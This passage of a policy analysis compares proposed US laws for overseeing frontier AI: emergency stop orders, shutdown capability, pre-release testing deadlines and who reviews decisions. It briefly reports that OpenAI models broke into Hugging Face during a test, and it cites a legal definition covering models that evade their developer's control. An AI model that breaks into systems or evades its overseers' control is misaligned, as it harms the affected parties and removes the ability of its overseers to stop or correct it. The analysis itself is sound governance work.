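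The government could instead do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on an OpenAI plan that also relies on private assessors, points out that there are only about five frontier labs. With so few labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

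The verification rules also have no fixed start date. They begin to apply a year after the under secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client, or later for a company that has only just become large enough. An under secretary who never found a suitable applicant would postpone the rules indefinitely, without anyone having to announce or sign that decision.

### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Development includes training, so the Secretary could halt a training run that no official had needed to approve. A company might argue that the bill doesn't yet cover a run that has used fewer than 10^26 operations, although the bill treats anyone who has started training a frontier model as a frontier developer.

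The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving weapons help that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

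The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which is broader than the usual meaning of "imminent" because a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A cautious Secretary could therefore stop many models. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a related point about several recent proposals, which rely on somebody recognising an imminent catastrophe but don't specify what evidence would show one.

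The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there isn't time, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons, lasts up to 90 days, and can continue for further periods if the Secretary makes a new finding each time. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days. The public gets a redacted copy of each final order, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional ones.

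The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order, but only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one. A Secretary who wants more discretion therefore has a reason not to publish them. Setting a deadline for publication would be a simple fix.

The bill would also make these orders the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include an informal request like the one OpenAI received in June. An administration could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason. Secretary Lutnick, for example, cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use Anthropic's models in his letter to the company.

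### Who reviews the order

A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary must then rule within 30 days, show the developer all the information behind the order, and prove that adequate evidence supports it. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. But the Secretary who issued the order also rules on it, either directly or by relying on a hearing officer whom the Secretary picked. The Secretary must consult the under secretary before making a finding, but the bill expressly denies the under secretary a veto.

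Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional questions. The federal district court in Washington can then set aside the final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. If the Secretary never issues a final order, the developer may never get to court. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without a judge looking at the evidence.

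A justified order could also lapse if the hearing runs past its deadline. Suppose Harrow, the imaginary developer, receives a provisional order on 1 June that stops its training run. It waits until 11 June to ask for a hearing, so a ruling is due by 11 July. The provisional order expires on 16 July. If the ruling comes on time, the Secretary has five days to issue a final order. If the hearing officer has not ruled by 16 July, the provisional order lapses and Harrow can restart the run.

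The Secretary couldn't simply try again, because a final order is lawful only while a provisional one is in force, and a second provisional order requires materially different facts. This protects companies from a Secretary who drags out a weak case, but it also gives Harrow a reason to flood the hearing with documents. A better rule would pause the clock when the developer causes the delay, or let a judge extend the provisional order for a week or two.

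### The November revision

In November, Trahan was reworking the bill and considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would require more reporting of safety incidents and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

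The biggest change is that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so a state could have a stricter regulator of its own. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reports. A similar provision in an earlier draft had drawn substantial criticism, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

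Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan published a summary of the new bill on 19 November, but that the text was still unpublished a week later. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the revised plan has a regulator in the Commerce Department but no binding federal safety standards. The reported changes don't assign the review of emergency orders to anyone more independent.

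### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model and would again put the regulator in the Commerce Department. This requirement is closer to an ordinary licence than anything in the FRONTIER Act, but like drug approval, it leaves the stages before release uncontrolled.

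The SAFE AI Act would come closer to controlling training. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November, and Jacobs's office says it includes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Transformer, the government could place its own evaluators inside AI companies and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators on site would see problems much earlier than an official who receives a file. They could also come to share the company's view of its risks, so regularly moving them between companies would help. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

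The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the NSA test models and the Commerce Department write the rules. Developers would give the NSA access to a model before its release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations to release the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

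Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is a fair objection to relying on them alone, at least for tests that involve weapons. But the NSA isn't a neutral judge of every model. It also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it could have a use for a model that is very good at hacking and would be dangerous in other hands. Separating the testers from the decider would reduce that conflict of interest.

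### Homeland Security's kill switch

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

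The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill also covers only systems that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A model still in training has earned nothing, so the bill can't replace a training licence.

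It could also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders are meant to be the only way to stop an imminent catastrophe. Another law could authorise such a stop only if it expressly referred to the relevant section of that Act. If Congress passed both bills without adding this reference, a company could challenge a shutdown order from Homeland Security by arguing that only the Commerce Secretary could issue it.

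### Congress as the licensing body

Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies and manage federal testing. All companies would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

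Jayapal modelled the system on the oversight of national banks. But today a single official, the Comptroller of the Currency, grants national bank charters. Giving the decision to Congress would be closer to the process used in 1791, when Congress voted to charter the first national bank.

The case for Congress is that its members are elected, their votes would be public, and whether a powerful company should exist is partly a political question. A company would have to persuade majorities in both chambers to get a charter, but the company or a rival might need to win over only a few committee chairs or party leaders to block one, because they decide which bills get a vote. Companies can also lawfully support members' election campaigns, which they can't do for a commissioner.

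The president would still have a say, because Congress normally needs to pass a law to give a decision legal force, and the president can veto it. A charter would therefore need the agreement of the House, the Senate and usually the president, which makes wrongful refusals likely even if every participant is careful.

Congress is also slow. By mid-September, 11 bills from Obernolte and Trahan's AI package had cleared a House committee, but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If 200 companies needed charters, Congress would vote on 20 renewals in an average year. Members would have little time to read the files and would mostly follow committee staff or party leaders. Voting on the company rather than on each model would at least keep Congress out of decisions that go out of date in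 months.

The table compares the bills. A dash means that the text, outline or report described above gives no rule.

| Bill | Decider | Appointment | Stage controlled | Duty to consult | Deadline | Result of a missed deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Under secretary in Commerce | President, with Senate consent | Release | Other agencies, where the under secretary thinks it appropriate | 90 days | None stated; release not banned | Second review; Commerce Secretary |
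| FRONTIER Act, July version (emergency orders) | Commerce Secretary | President, with Senate consent | Training, release and internal use | The under secretary, who has no veto | Ruling 30 days after a hearing request | Order lapses by day 45 | Secretary's own hearing, then courts in Washington |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator in Commerce | – | Release | – | – | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act | Regulator in Commerce | – | Emergency stops; growth in capabilities | – | – | – | – |
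| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce's rules | President, with Senate consent, for the NSA's director | Release | Commerce coordinates the rules with Defense and the NSA | 30 days, plus up to 30 | Release allowed | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | President, with Senate consent, for its secretary | Systems on offer to others | Commerce and intelligence officials | – | – | – |
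| National AI Charter Act | Congress for the largest companies; a new authority for others | Election, for Congress | The company; release of high-risk systems | State attorneys general advise the authority | Reapproval every ten years | – | – |

### An unfinished evaluation on the last day

A review deadline helps a developer only if something happens when the government misses it. Suppose Harrow gives the government's testers access to its finished model on 1 March. They have 30 days and take the 30-day extension, so their time runs out on 30 April. By then the model has passed the cyber tests. In the biology tests it once gave a worrying answer about a pathogen, and the testers need two more weeks to find out whether it could do so reliably.

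Under the American AI Security Act's rule, Harrow could release the model on 1 May. The testers might be able to ask for an emergency order if another law provides for one, but a single answer that they can't reproduce is weak evidence of an imminent catastrophe. If the answer turns out to matter, the government has to stop a model that people are already using. It can do that while the model runs on Harrow's own computers, but not if Harrow has published the weights, because anyone could have copied them.

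If the law forbids release until the review is complete, Harrow has to wait. A two-week delay would be a small burden for protection against a pathogen, but the testers no longer have a firm deadline, so the delay could stretch to two months. Harrow could ask a court to order a decision, but that would probably take longer than the remaining tests.

To see roughly how much the rule matters, suppose reviewers fail to finish 30% of reviews on time and reach the wrong answer in 20% of those they finish, whether or not the model is safe.

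| When time runs out | Unsafe models released | Safe models held back on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| Release allowed | 44% | 14% |
| Release forbidden | 14% | 44% |

The agency's capacity therefore matters as much as its judgement. If it loses staff and finishes only 40% of reviews on time, 68% of unsafe models get out under the first rule. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar point about OpenAI's plan, whose requirement has force only to the extent that the government's testers can keep up with new models. A president who wanted faster releases could cut the testing budget without overruling anybody. If release were forbidden until a review was finished, the same cut would block nearly everyone, so the companies would lobby for a well-funded agency.

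The better default depends on how much harm an unsafe model would do and how much benefit is lost by holding back a safe one. If one late application in ten is unsafe, and forbidding release destroys the whole value of a safe model, forbidding is better once the harm from an unsafe model exceeds nine times the benefit of a safe one. But a late review usually only delays a safe model. If the delay loses a tenth of the benefit, forbidding is better once the harm exceeds 0.9 times the full benefit, which is a low threshold for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

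Either default also lets a decider avoid signing a difficult decision. Under the first rule, an official who doesn't want to approve Harrow's model can let the deadline pass, and the model goes on sale without anyone approving it. Under the second, the official can refuse it by doing nothing. A divided board could do the same by failing to reach a majority. The statute could require a named official to sign a public statement on the last day that lists the unfinished tests and either allows release or extends the review for a short fixed period. The review period should also pause while a developer owes the testers an answer, or developers could win approval by replying slowly.

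### Emergencies and ordinary licences

Most of the bills give a department the power to issue emergency orders, which in practice means the secretary or the secretary's delegate decides. This seems right for the first few days of an emergency, when speed matters most.

But a single official can also fail to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary has no deadline to respond and doesn't have to explain a decision not to act. The verifier can't stop the model on its own, even if the Secretary is a friend of the company or can't be reached.

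Congress could let either of two officials order a model stopped for a few days. Suppose that, among the cases referred to them, each official would fail to stop 20% of dangerous models and would wrongly stop 20% of safe ones. If they judge independently and either can act alone, they would miss only 4% of the dangerous models but wrongly stop 36% of the safe ones. This would be a bad way to grant licences, but it could be worthwhile for such a short order, since a wrongful stop wastes a few days of computing and a missed emergency could kill people.

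Someone other than the official who orders a shutdown should confirm it, because an official who has just shut down a famous product will find it embarrassing to admit a mistake. Anthropic's proposed bill goes furthest in this direction. Under it, only a federal judge could halt a model, on an application from the Commerce Department, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. A judge is independent of the president and can act within hours when necessary, but probably knows little about AI. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in making such orders hard to get. Having a judge or an expert panel confirm the Secretary's order afterwards would keep most of the speed of letting one official decide.

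Ordinary licensing leaves time to ask more people than an emergency does. Even the first 30 days under the American AI Security Act would be enough for three panel members to read a file and write separate opinions. Some licensing decisions are also harder to reverse, such as allowing a model's weights to be published. A separate licensing body also helps because the emergency official would have no earlier approval to defend, whereas an official who licensed a run may be slow to believe months later that it is dangerous.

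The objection to separate deciders is that the emergency official would be unfamiliar with a complicated case. Both deciders would therefore need access to the same testing staff and records, and the staff should be able to go directly to either one. None of these bills combines a single official for emergencies with a body that votes on ordinary licences, although President Carter gave the nuclear commission roughly this arrangement in 1980.

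### Prospects in Congress

The FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, when Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The AI Kill Switch Act is in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. The American AI Security Act went to two House committees after its introduction on 10 November. The SAFE AI Act and the National AI Charter Act are still outlines that no member has introduced as bills. Senate negotiators have also worked on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

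Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but President Trump can veto what they pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects pressure for frontier safety rules and some openings for bipartisan bills, but is unsure of their scope and timing. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is already drafting another bill on testing and audits.
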